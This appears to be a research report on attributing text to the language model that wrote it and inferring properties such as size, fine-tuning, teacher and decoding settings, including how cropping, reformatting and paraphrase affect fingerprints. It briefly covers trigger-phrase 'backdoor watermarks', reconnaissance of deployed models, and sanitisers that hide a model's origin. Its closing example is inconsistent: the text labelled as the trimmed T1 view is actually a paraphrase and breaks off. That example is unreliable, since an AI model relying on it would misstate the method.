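# Inferring a language model's properties from its text when the text is cut, reformatted, shuffled or rewritten

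## How a text gives away facts about the model that wrote it

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Different models leave different statistical traces in their ordinary output, and a classifier can often use these traces to tell which of several candidate models wrote a given text. Researchers call this task *attribution* and the traces a *fingerprint*. They have also tried to infer a model's size, whether someone fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower set of examples), which "teacher" model supplied the answers it learned from, and how its operator set the randomness of its output. In this report, a *model property* is any such fact, including the model's identity, and the *observer* is whoever runs the classifier and sees only the text.

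### Where the differences come from

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{\ell_v/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{\ell_u/T}}$$

Here $\ell_v$ is the score of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator chooses. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the few most likely tokens. Operators can also exclude unlikely tokens or penalise repeated ones. *API-TAIL* (2026), a TokenRhythm Technologies paper on auditing commercial model services, reports that operators usually do not document these decoding settings.

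A single token reveals almost nothing about which model wrote it, but slight differences between models add up over an answer of 400 tokens. Suppose that "the" makes up 5% of one model's tokens and 4% of another's. The expected counts are then 20 and 16, but each count varies randomly by about four in either direction, so this word alone can't reliably distinguish the models. Combining it with a few hundred other words that have gaps of that size can distinguish them well.

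Training determines the scores, and separately trained models can end up with different ones even though most share the same basic architecture, learn by predicting the next token, and read much of the same web text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave identical prompts to five commercial chat models from 2024 and measured the overlap in single words between answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.660 for two answers from the same model and 0.499 for two from different models.

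An experiment in the same work comes close to showing the cause. The researchers fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same set of dialogues written by ChatGPT. (A base model has learned to continue text but not yet to answer questions.) A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. They then fine-tuned a single base model, Qwen2.5 7B, once on Llama's answers and once on Gemma's, and a classifier told the two resulting models apart with 98.9% accuracy. Much of a model's recognisable manner therefore seems to come from the examples in its last stages of training, and a model that learns from another's answers picks up some of the other's manner.

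### Four kinds of signal

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, sort the traces into four groups. The examples below come from Sun and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o, which they label ChatGPT, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later releases may well have other habits.

*Behavioural* signals come from how a model lays out its answer, including its length, number of paragraphs, headings, lists, punctuation and repetition. ChatGPT tended to bold the key point of each list item and add a heading, while many of Claude's answers had no bold or headings. Chat models write this formatting in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which double asterisks around a word make it bold.

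*Stylometric* signals come from grammar and function words. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the four other models. Modarres and colleagues also count sequences of parts of speech, such as an article followed by an adjective and a noun, and measure how varied the vocabulary is.

*Lexical* signals are words and character sequences. "Certainly", "such as" and "overall" pointed to ChatGPT, while "according to" and "based on" pointed to Claude. Short character sequences, typically three to five characters long, capture word endings and spelling habits that a list of whole words would miss.

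*Semantic* signals come from the content of an answer. Sun and colleagues had another language model describe the differences between paired answers. According to its summary, ChatGPT gave background and broader context, while Claude kept to the essential points.

The groups overlap. Modarres and colleagues capture the semantic signal with a numerical summary of each text's meaning, and attribution from that summary got worse when they removed only formatting, capitals and punctuation. Those changes would hardly affect a pure measure of meaning. They conclude that the summary also carries some lexical and stylistic information, so a result labeled "semantic" does not prove that an observer uses content alone.

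### From a text to a prediction

A *classifier* is a program that learns to sort items into categories from labelled examples. To attribute text to a model, a researcher collects many answers from each candidate model, usually to the same prompts, and labels each answer with its source. Training adjusts the classifier's weights until its predictions match the labels. The researcher then tests the classifier on answers not used in training.

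The classifier needs numbers rather than words, and there are two common ways of supplying them. *TF-IDF*, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, counts each word or character sequence in a text and gives more weight to the rarer ones. In its plain form the value of term $t$ in text $d$ is

$$\text{tfidf}(t,d)=\text{tf}(t,d)\times\log\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

where $\text{tf}(t,d)$ is the number of times $t$ occurs in $d$, $N$ is the number of texts in the collection, and $\text{df}(t)$ is the number of texts that contain $t$. In a collection of 1,000 answers, a word that occurs in 50 of them gets a factor of $\log 20$, or about 3, and a word that occurs in all of them gets zero. Zero would throw away the function words, which carry signal, so common software adds one to the logarithm. A simple classifier such as logistic regression then learns one weight per term and candidate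 model, adds up the weighted values and turns the totals into probabilities. Its weights are open to inspection, and Sun and colleagues found their characteristic phrases by ranking them.

An *embedding* is a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that a neural network computes from a whole text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Modarres and colleagues took embeddings from a ready-made network and trained only a simple classifier on them. Sun and colleagues kept training the network itself to identify which model wrote a text, so it can learn any differences between the models' writing, including style.

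*Accuracy* is the share of test texts that the classifier assigns to the right source. It means little without the *chance level*, the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% with two equally likely models, 20% with five and 12.5% with eight. Sun and colleagues' classifier reached 97.1% with five. If some sources are more common than others, always naming the most common one is more accurate than guessing evenly among them. In the collection used in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Žatuchin, 2026), one of the five systems wrote 31.5% of the answers, so a program that always named that system would be right 31.5% of the time.

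Most attribution classifiers also have to name one of their candidates, even when none of the candidates wrote the text. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without any answers from Grok, xAI's model, and then gave it Grok's answers. It attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. An observer who cannot list all the plausible sources therefore learns only which candidate the text most resembles, not which model wrote it.

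### Passive and active inference

In *passive inference*, the observer works with whatever text is available from the model. A typical example is Žatuchin's use of stored answers from earlier studies to consumer questions about gifts, companies and brands. In *active inference*, the observer chooses questions to send to the model and studies the replies.

The best-known active method is *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), which tells 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy after as few as eight questions. A good question must meet two competing requirements. Different models should answer it differently, while the same model should answer it similarly under any decoding settings and any standing instructions from the application's developer. Questions about the model's own history work well. A model asked for the size of its training set will often give a made-up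 figure, but the figure tends to be specific to the version.

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Pasquini and colleagues found that openchat_3.5, an open model, identified itself as ChatGPT, and that one version of Google's Gemma identified itself as GPT-3.

Active inference requires access to the running system. A teacher with an essay or a moderator with a batch of posts has only the text, so they can use only passive inference.

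### Fingerprints and watermarks

A fingerprint in this sense is an unintended result of training. A *watermark* is inserted on purpose, for example by using a secret key to bias the choice of tokens. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of both, distinguishes them by how an observer checks for them. The observer checks a fingerprint by measuring how similar the text is to samples from candidate models, and checks a watermark with a key. Watermarks give stronger evidence, but the operator has to act before the text is generated. Fingerprinting needs no cooperation, though its results are probabilistic.

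Researchers do not use "fingerprint" and "watermark" consistently. Some train a model to give a set reply to a secret trigger phrase so that its owner can recognise it later. Liu and colleagues point out that one group calls this "instructional fingerprinting" and another calls it "backdoor watermarking". Under the distinction drawn here, it is a watermark. Evidence about how well such planted marks survive editing does not carry over to natural fingerprints, or vice versa.

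### Who wants the inference, and who wants to prevent it

Customers of a model service pay for a named model but cannot see which model produced the text they receive. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer programmers access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers and tested 24 model offerings from three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed a fingerprint check. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers, so research that relied on resellers may attribute results to a model that didn't produce them. The researchers note that a fingerprint match with another model supports a charge of substitution but doesn't prove it.

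A dishonest service can use the advertised model for most answers and a cheaper one for the rest, a practice that *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. According to *API-TAIL*, this is hard to catch because honest providers' undocumented decoding settings also change the statistics of the text, and an auditor must not mistake those changes for fraud.

Others want to trace *distillation*, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when competitors do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic could examine its own account records, but an outsider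 has only what the models write. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tries to identify the teacher from that text alone. Its method profiles each candidate teacher's habits across many prompts and checks whether the student is unusually close to one of them. In an evaluation where the true teacher was always among the candidates, it picked the documented teacher for every student model.

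One reason to prevent this inference is security. Pasquini and colleagues compare LLMmap to the reconnaissance before a break-in. An attacker who learns that an application runs on a particular open model can download a copy, find inputs that make it misbehave, and then use them against the application.

A company that builds its product on another firm's model may also have commercial reasons to hide the supplier from customers or rivals. These reasons can be innocent, but the secrecy can also keep customers from learning something they would want to know. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, reports an allegation by Anthropic that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi chatbot, passed nearly 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic's models over ten days, mostly to Claude Opus, and showed users the replies. Moonshot declined to comment. If the allegation is true, Kimi's users were reading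 Claude's text presented as Kimi's, and the only clue available to them was a fingerprint in the text. A provider that wants to remove this clue can add a *sanitiser*, a step between model and reader that alters each output to hide its origin.

### From human authors to damaged text

Long before language models existed, scholars attributed disputed writings to human authors by their function words, syntax and character sequences. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) lists these features before applying the idea to language models. In *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models* (2020), Tay, Bahri and colleagues applied it to variants of one model, Grover, which generates news articles. They generated articles with three model sizes, several decoding settings and opening passages of different lengths, then tested whether classifiers could recover each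 choice from the articles. The classifiers beat guessing by a wide margin on some decoding settings, by less on model size, and barely at all on some of the differences in opening length. Classifiers that ignored word order did about as well as those that used it.

Sun and colleagues studied the question in commercial chat models in 2025. Their results agree with the earlier work about word order but not about decoding settings, which they could hardly recover from the answers of a small Llama model. The generators and the settings compared were different, so neither finding refutes the other. By 2026 Modarres and colleagues were using 19 models from eight families to study how much of the fingerprint remains after someone tampers with the text.

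Text seldom reaches an observer as the model wrote it. A journalist may quote two sentences, an office worker may paste an answer into an email and lose the headings and bold type, and a student may change some words or have the whole text translated. Any such change between generation and reading is a *perturbation*, and each kind damages different signals. Quotation removes the overall length and often the telltale opening. Pasting as plain text removes much of the behavioural signal but keeps the words. Translation replaces every word, though the layout and content may survive.

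Perturbation can also create a false signal. The software that collected Žatuchin's answers capped their length, and in one part of the collection 83.1% of the answers from Gemini 3 Flash broke off mid-sentence, compared with 2.2% of those from GPT-5.2. A classifier could have scored well there by associating unfinished text with Gemini, even though the breaks resulted from the collecting software and its cap. To prevent this, Žatuchin cut every answer to its first 800 characters, so that the classifier could no longer use where a text stopped as a clue.

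## Choosing a property and measuring it on intact text

A robustness test compares a classifier's accuracy on perturbed text with its baseline accuracy on the original text. The accuracy on perturbed text can only be interpreted against that baseline. An accuracy of 60% on shuffled answers is a large drop if the classifier scored 97% on the originals, but a small one if it scored 62%. The baseline must also be well above chance. If a classifier recovers a property with 52% accuracy where guessing gives 50%, there is almost no signal for a perturbation to remove, and any sanitiser will look effective.

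Baseline accuracy on ordinary text ranges from nearly perfect to barely above chance, depending mostly on the property being inferred. Telling unrelated models apart is one of the easier tasks.

### Which of several unrelated models wrote the text

Sun and colleagues tested attribution in three groups of models. The first group contained the five commercial chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). The second contained four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters trained to follow instructions (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral v3), and the third contained the base versions of those four. The researchers collected 11,000 texts from each model, trained the classifier on 10,000 and tested it on the other 1,000. The chat and instruction-following models answered prompts from UltraChat, a collection of mostly synthetic dialogues, while the base models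 continued passages of web text.

The classifier was LLM2vec, a language model converted into an embedding network, with an added final layer that had one output per candidate. It was fine-tuned for three passes over the data and read only the first 512 tokens of each text. The "intact" baseline therefore covers only the opening of any longer answer, which matters when measuring the effect of cutting texts short.

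The classifier reached 97.1% accuracy among the five chat models, where chance is 20%. It reached 96.3% among the four instruction-following models and 87.3% among the four base models, where chance is 25% for both. Every pair of chat models was separable with at least 97.2% accuracy.

These figures depend a good deal on the classifier, even when the models and texts are the same. Four older networks (ELMo, BERT, T5 and GPT-2), fine-tuned on the same chat answers, scored between 90.5% and 92.1%. Logistic regression on TF-IDF counts of words and word pairs scored 85.5%. Sun and colleagues compare that 85.5% with the 95.1% that LLM2vec scored on text without punctuation or formatting, presumably because word counts ignore most of those marks.

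Accuracy also rose with the amount of training data, levelling off at about 10,000 texts per model. With only ten training texts, the classifier still reached 40.3% accuracy among the four instruction-following models.

Modarres and colleagues used much less text and more candidate models. They took 200 prompts from each of four sources, dropped one near-duplicate, and gave the remaining 799 to eight models, one per family: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. All eight ran at temperature 1.0 with a top-p of 0.9, which means each token was sampled from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities added up to at least 0.9.

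The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the prompts into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and rotating until each part had served as the test set. All eight answers to a prompt stay in the same part, as do the altered versions of those answers used in later tests, so the classifier is never tested on a prompt used in training. A replication needs the same rule, because otherwise the classifier could be trained on an intact answer and tested on an altered version of it.

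Their main classifier was logistic regression, which they ran on each group of signals separately and then on all four together. Guessing gives 12.5%.

| Signals | Accuracy on intact text |
|---|---|
| Behavioural (25 counts of length, layout, punctuation and repetition) | 52.4% |
| Stylometric (vocabulary measures and part-of-speech sequences) | 60.7% |
| Semantic (a ready-made embedding) | 66.0% |
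| Lexical (TF-IDF on words and character sequences) | 80.1% |
| All four combined | 81.4% |

The lexical counts account for nearly all of the combined figure, and the other three groups together add 1.3 points. Replacing logistic regression with a small neural network raised the combined figure only to 82.0%. Modarres and colleagues got 83.8% from a variant of the embedding in which they subtracted the average of all eight models' answers to the same prompt, leaving only what was peculiar to each model. This requires the other seven models' answers, which an ordinary observer with a single text doesn't have, and they use it only as a diagnostic.

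The two studies differ in too many ways for their results, 97.1% and 81.4%, to show that models became harder to tell apart between 2025 and 2026. Sun and colleagues trained on 10,000 answers per model and fine-tuned a whole network to choose among five models. Modarres and colleagues trained on about 640 answers per model and fed fixed measurements to a simple classifier, which had the harder task of choosing among eight. The studies also used different models and prompts. Of the 799 prompts in the Modarres study, 80 ask for a rewrite of a supplied passage or a synthesis of supplied notes, which leaves less room for a model's own habits.

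The difference in the number of candidates can be roughly corrected. If $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ the chance level, then

$$\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

is the share of the distance from guessing to perfection that the classifier covers. The two headline figures become 96% and 79%. For the most similar classifiers in the two studies, logistic regression on TF-IDF, the shares are 82% and 77%, although one of them had about fifteen times as much training text per model. Much of the gap between the headlines therefore probably comes from the classifier and its training data. Only a run of both classifiers on one set of texts would settle it. The practical lesson is that a tester has to measure the baseline with the same models, prompts and classifier as the perturbed condition, and can't borrow one from a published paper.

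### Size, version and training stage within a family

Models from one family share much of their training data and procedure, and are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified which of four Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, had produced an answer 59.8% of the time (chance is 25%). In pairwise tests, accuracy ranged from 63.1% for the 14 and 32 billion models to 85.5% for the 14 and 72 billion models (chance is 50%).

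Modarres and colleagues used the combined features to tell apart pairs of models within several families. Accuracy was 61.4% for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and 62.3% for Qwen3 8B and 14B. It was higher for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini (79.4%) and for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 (82.9%), and highest for two releases of Mistral Small that both have 24 billion parameters (94.4%). A new round of training can evidently change a model's writing more than a ninefold difference in size does, but it doesn't always. Accuracy was only 66.4% for Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B.

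These results are often described as inferring model size, which slightly overstates them. The classifier learned to recognise four particular Qwen models from labelled samples of each, and the experiment doesn't show that it could estimate the size of a fifth model from its text. The same reservation applies to Tay and colleagues' classifiers, which distinguished between three sizes of Grover with at most 43.7% accuracy, against 33.3% for guessing.

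The stage of training looks much easier to infer. Sun and colleagues report 96.8% accuracy in telling the base version of Qwen2.5 7B from the instruction-following version. That is plausible, but they do not say whether both versions received the same prompts for this comparison. In their main experiments, the base models continued web pages, the instruction-following models answered dialogue prompts, and the two groups used different decoding settings. If the prompts also differed in this comparison, some of the 96.8% may come from the subject matter, and the figure would be a poor baseline for a robustness test.

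### Students and teachers

One question about distillation is whether an observer can tell a student model's text from its teacher's. Modarres and colleagues tested this on three pairs and scored 74.6% for a Llama model and its student, 77.9% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair, where guessing gives 50%. A student can thus pick up much of its teacher's style and still be distinguishable from it.

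The other question is which of several teachers a student learned from. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) studied students trained for summarising, question answering and following instructions. They found that overlap in word sequences was an unreliable guide to the teacher. Part-of-speech patterns worked better, because students tended to reproduce the ones their teachers preferred.

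Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, trained their own student models so that they would know each one's teacher. They fine-tuned four small models on the outputs of three teachers, kept the 19 students that had improved, and tested several methods for picking the teacher from four candidates. One method chose the candidate whose answers had embeddings most similar to those of the student's answers. It was right for every student of Llama 3.3 70B, 16.7% of those of Qwen3 8B, and none of those of GPT-OSS 120B.

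Their own method was right for all 19, but it needs more than text. The researchers take a candidate teacher's answer $y$ and measure how surprising each token of it is to the student $S$, as an average negative log-probability $\ell_S(y)$. They do the same with an earlier version $R$ of the student, and score the candidate by the difference:

$$\ell_R(y)-\ell_S(y)$$

A high score means that the later training made this teacher's writing more predictable. The comparison with the earlier version is necessary because some teachers write text that any model predicts easily. When the researchers used only the student's probabilities, they never identified GPT-OSS 120B as the teacher. An observer who sees only the student's text has neither set of probabilities. However, the part-of-speech patterns that Wadhwa and colleagues found are visible in the text, so such an observer may still be able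 to infer the property at least partly.

### Fine-tuning in measured steps

Teachers and students differ in many ways at once. To find out how small a change in a model can be before its text stops giving the change away, Modarres and colleagues built a series of models that differ by controlled amounts. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and learns a compact update $\Delta W$ to add to them. The researchers trained the update once and then added only a fraction $\alpha$ of it:

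$$W_\alpha = W_0+\alpha\,\Delta W$$

They did this for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, each trained separately on 1,200 problems from two mathematics collections, GSM8K and MATH. The fraction took eight values from 0 to 1. Every version then answered the same 799 general prompts as before, few of which involve mathematics.

When the comparison was the unadapted model, the classifier's accuracy rose with $\alpha$. Averaged over all strengths and both collections, it was 58% to 60% for Llama and 68% to 70% for Qwen, depending on which group of signals the classifier used. When the comparison was the next weaker version, accuracy averaged 51% to 53% for Llama and 55% to 57% for Qwen. Each comparison uses 1,598 answers, which gives a single result a standard error of about 1.25 points, so an accuracy of 52% for one pair of neighbouring Llama versions is indistinguishable from guessing.

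The experiment also addresses a weakness in the identity results, which is that some of the recognisable traces in text from a commercial service may come from the provider's software or hidden instructions rather than the model itself. Only the weights changed in this experiment, and a trace still appeared.

The experiment doesn't show whether an observer could detect fine-tuning in general. The classifier was trained on labelled answers from both versions of the model and learned to tell those two apart. An observer who suspects that a company has adapted a public model can download the original, but usually has no labelled samples of the adapted version apart from the texts in question. Testing for fine-tuning in general would require training the classifier on text from some adapted models and trying it on text from others.

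### Models that differ only in their training run

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, went further and removed almost every difference between the models. They first fine-tuned a classifier to distinguish six public base models of about 7 billion parameters, each trained on different data. It reached 85.0% accuracy, where chance is 16.7%. They then trained their own models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text, varying one thing at a time. Each of these comparisons involved three models, so chance is 33.3%.

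| What differed between the three models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters (0.5, 1 and 3 billion) | 55.6% |
| Learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) | 49.4% |
| Random seed (initial weights and order of the data) | 46.1% |
| Weight decay (a pull that keeps the weights small) | 43.0% |
| Initial weights only | 39.9% |

Even when models share the same architecture, data and settings and differ only in their random seed, their text carries some trace of which run produced it. A simple classifier that counted word pieces identified the run with 44.5% accuracy, nearly as well as the neural network, so most of this trace lies in how often each model uses particular words. Counting word pieces also worked better when the models differed in the order of their data than when they differed in their initial weights. The effect also appeared in fine-tuning, where three copies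 of one model, fine-tuned on the same examples in different orders, could be told apart with 40.3% accuracy.

With 10,000 texts in the test set, even 39.9% accuracy is far above what chance would produce. But an observer might not be able to exploit this signal. The researchers trained their classifiers on up to a million texts from each model, and accuracy grew only with the logarithm of that number. The signal also faded when they continued training the models to a trillion tokens, presumably because models trained longer on the same data write more alike. This makes it an unpromising starting point for a robustness test, since 40% accuracy can fall less than seven points before it reaches chance.

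### Decoding settings

On temperature and sampling rules, Tay and colleagues' good results appear to conflict with Sun and colleagues' poor ones.

Tay and colleagues used Grover to generate about 90,000 news articles under each setting and gave the classifiers up to 500 tokens of each article. Their best classifier distinguished top-p values of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 with 70.2% accuracy, against 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 55.4% when the values were closer together, at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. With five top-p values, accuracy was 59.7%, against 20% for guessing. For top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely tokens, accuracy was 40.5% among five values of k.

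Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the decoding method behind answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, comparing greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token), plain sampling, top-k and top-p. Greedy decoding and plain sampling were the easiest pair to tell apart, with 59.6% accuracy, while accuracy for top-k and plain sampling was exactly 50%. Accuracy was 37.9% when the classifier had to distinguish five temperatures from 0 to 1.

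The findings conflict partly because the papers describe nearly the same result, at the same chance level, in different ways. Sun and colleagues call 37.9% accuracy among five temperatures only marginally better than chance, while Tay and colleagues treat 40.5% among five values of k as evidence that the setting leaves detectable traces.

The results still differ for top-p, and several features of the studies could explain why. Tay and colleagues compared different values of a single setting, including some severe cuts. Sun and colleagues compared methods at unstated values of k and p, which may have been mild cuts that change little. Tay and colleagues also had many more texts per setting than the 10,000 that Sun and colleagues normally trained on. The classifier probably doesn't explain the difference, because the team with the weaker results used the stronger classifier.

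The type of model may matter most, though neither study tested this explanation. Grover continued news stories, where many words could reasonably come next. A model trained to follow instructions tends to put most of its probability on a few tokens. If one token has 98% of the probability, the temperature or a cut-off will rarely change which token is chosen.

An observer who has more than the text can do better. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, runs a finished text through a language model and records the score that the model gives to every possible token at each position. The estimate is the temperature $\hat T$ at which the scores of the tokens in the text add up to what the model would be expected to produce:

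$$\sum_i \ell_{i,\text{observed}}=\sum_i\sum_v p_i(v\mid\hat T)\,\ell_{i,v}$$

Here $\ell_{i,v}$ is the score of token $v$ at position $i$, and $p_i(v\mid\hat T)$ is its probability at temperature $\hat T$. A text with many low-scoring tokens gets a high temperature estimate.

When the same model wrote and scored the text, the temperature estimates were close to the truth for most of the small and medium-sized models that Mikhaylovskiy tried. They failed at very low temperatures, where different settings produce identical text. Scoring with a closely related model often worked almost as well. With an unrelated scorer, the estimated and true temperatures could show little or no correlation, as when a small Gemma model scored text from Qwen3 14B. The texts began from a single random token, with no prompt. Someone examining a chat answer usually doesn't have the question, so the scores would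 be less accurate than in this experiment.

Active inference avoids the problem by sending the same prompt many times. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts that a model should continue with many different single words, such as a list of randomly chosen nouns. If k is 40, only 40 different first words will ever appear, no matter how many times the prompt is sent. The researchers tested this on 100 simulated systems per model, with k between 1 and 500, and their estimate was within five of the true value for 71% to 81% of the systems.

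To estimate top-p, they recorded which words appeared after a prompt and added up those words' probabilities in a known distribution for the same prompt. For ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, this gave a p of about 0.81, which they could not verify. This method measures the cut-off almost directly, whereas a passive observer has to infer it from one draw at each position. Success with active inference is therefore weak evidence that a setting can be recovered from ordinary text.

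### Training data and parameter count

The clearest results on two further properties also come from active inference. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on conversations between patients and doctors in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female, then tried to recover that proportion. They prompted each model for 6,000 medical conversations and had GPT-4o label the patient's gender in each.

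The accuracy of the estimates depended on how the model was trained. When Llama 3 learned to predict the whole conversation, the estimates were off by about one percentage point on average. When it learned to predict only the doctor's replies, they were off by about 14 points, which is no better than answering "50%" every time (13 points on average). The patient's gender appears mostly in the patient's own words, which the model does not learn to produce in the second case. A more elaborate attack cut the error to about 9 points, but it requires knowledge of the training procedure and similar data.

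*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's number of parameters from how well it completes sentences from famous works such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Nearly every model was trained on these texts, and larger models memorize more of them. Nikolić sent each model 123,000 prompts, condensed the results into one score per model, and fitted a curve from score to size on 19 open models with between 8 and 405 billion parameters. He then estimated each model's size from a curve fitted to the other 18, and every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. Unlike the classifiers for Qwen and Grover, this method measures size, because it works on models that weren't used to fit the curve.

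The method is limited to models that use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those Nikolić gives only a lower limit. On 16 open models of this type, the limit was always below the true size, ranging from 11% to 86% of it.

### The baselines side by side

All figures below are for unaltered text. For rows marked "text" in the access column, the observer also needs labelled samples from every candidate to train the classifier.

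| Property | Study | Access needed | Accuracy | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, five chat models | Sun and colleagues | Text | 97.1% (85.5% with word counts) | 20% |
| Identity, eight families | Modarres and colleagues | Text | 81.4% | 12.5% |
| Identity, six base models | Suzuki and colleagues | Text | 85.0% | 16.7% |
| Base or instruction-following version | Sun and colleagues | Text | 96.8%, possibly inflated by different prompts | 50% |
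| Student or teacher | Modarres and colleagues | Text | 74.6–99.6% | 50% |
| Which of four teachers | Rawat and colleagues | Token probabilities from the student and an earlier version | 100% of 19 students | 25% |
| Which of four Qwen2.5 sizes | Sun and colleagues | Text | 59.8% | 25% |
| LoRA-adapted or original model | Modarres and colleagues | Text | 58–70% | 50% |
| Neighbouring LoRA strengths | Modarres and colleagues | Text | 51–57% | 50% |
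| Which of three random seeds | Suzuki and colleagues | Text, in very large amounts | 46.1% | 33.3% |
| Which of five top-p values | Tay and colleagues | Text | 59.7% | 20% |
| Sampling method, in pairs | Sun and colleagues | Text | 50.0–59.6% | 50% |
| Which of five temperatures | Sun and colleagues | Text | 37.9% | 20% |
| Temperature as a number | Mikhaylovskiy | Text, plus token scores from the same or a related model | Close for most models, except at extreme temperatures | Not applicable |
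| Value of k in top-k sampling | Ippolito and colleagues | Active: repeated queries | Within 5 for 71–81% of systems | Not applicable |
| Share of female patients in the training data | Huang and colleagues | Active: 6,000 generated conversations | Off by about 1 or 14 points, depending on the training | Off by 13 points if always answering 50% |
| Number of parameters | Nikolić | Active: 123,000 queries | Within a factor of two for all 19 models | Not applicable |

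## Designing the test: what to alter and whether to retrain the classifier

A tester has to make several decisions before running any classifier on perturbed text, in roughly this order:

1. Choose the property and the candidate models, and collect every candidate's answers to the same prompts.
2. Divide the prompts, rather than the individual answers, into a training part and a test part.
3. Define each perturbation as a rule that someone could apply to a text without knowing which model wrote it.
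4. Decide whether the classifier will train on intact or perturbed text.
5. Report each accuracy beside the baseline and the chance level, with an estimate of the sampling error.

The choice of training text can change the conclusion completely, and researchers do not always state which they used.

### Splitting by prompt

If a tester collects several thousand answers, makes a cropped copy of each, and divides all the texts at random into training and test sets, many of the cropped copies in the test set will have their originals in the training set. Suppose one of Claude's answers is a story about a baker named Marlow, and that name may occur nowhere else in the collection. The classifier can learn that "Marlow" goes with Claude and recognise the cropped copy by the name alone. The tester would conclude that Claude's style survives cropping, even though the classifier had relied on a name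 rather than on style.

Splitting by prompt keeps an answer and its altered copies in the same part, which prevents this leak. Using the same prompts for every candidate prevents another leak, because the subject of an answer then gives no clue to its source.

The rule also covers anything else the classifier learns from data. In each of their five rounds, Modarres and colleagues built the TF-IDF vocabulary and scaled the other measurements using only the training prompts. They set aside a fifth of those prompts to choose the classifier's regularisation, a penalty that keeps its weights small. They drew each round's test prompts from all four prompt collections so that no round was mostly one kind of task. They used the same split of prompts for every kind of perturbation, so any two conditions can be compared answer by answer.

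Sun and colleagues do not state whether they kept answers to the same prompt together when splitting the data into training and test sets. Any leakage probably made little difference to their results, since their classifiers also did well on prompts from other collections.

### Eight versions of each answer

Modarres and colleagues test eight versions of every answer, which they call views. Their labels are a convenient shorthand for different amounts of damage.

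| View | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing |
| T1 | Some words go from the beginning and the end |
| T2 | As T1, and formatting goes too |
| T3 | As T2, and capitals, punctuation, symbols and emojis go too |
| P1 | A language model paraphrases about a third of the sentences in T0 |
| P2 | A language model paraphrases the whole of T0 |
| P1* | P1, followed by the T3 treatment |
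| P2* | P2, followed by the T3 treatment |

The number of words that T1 removes depends on the length of the answer. Answers of up to 10 words stay as they are. Those of 11 to 20 words lose one word from each end, those of 21 to 50 words lose five, and longer answers lose 15. Here is an invented 60-word answer to a question about storing tomatoes, as the model wrote it (T0):

```
**Storing tomatoes**

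Great question! Keep ripe tomatoes at room temperature
and away from direct sunlight.

- **Unripe:** Leave them uncovered on the counter until they soften.
- **Ripe:** Eat them within two or three days.
- **Cut:** Wrap them and refrigerate; use within 24 hours.

Cold slows ripening, but it also dulls the flavour.
Let me know if you'd like some simple recipes!
```

T1 takes 15 words from each end:

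Unripe ones should be left uncovered on the counter until they soften. Ripe ones should be eaten within two or three days. Cut ones should be wrapped, refrigerated and used within 24 hours.

Cold slows ripening,
```

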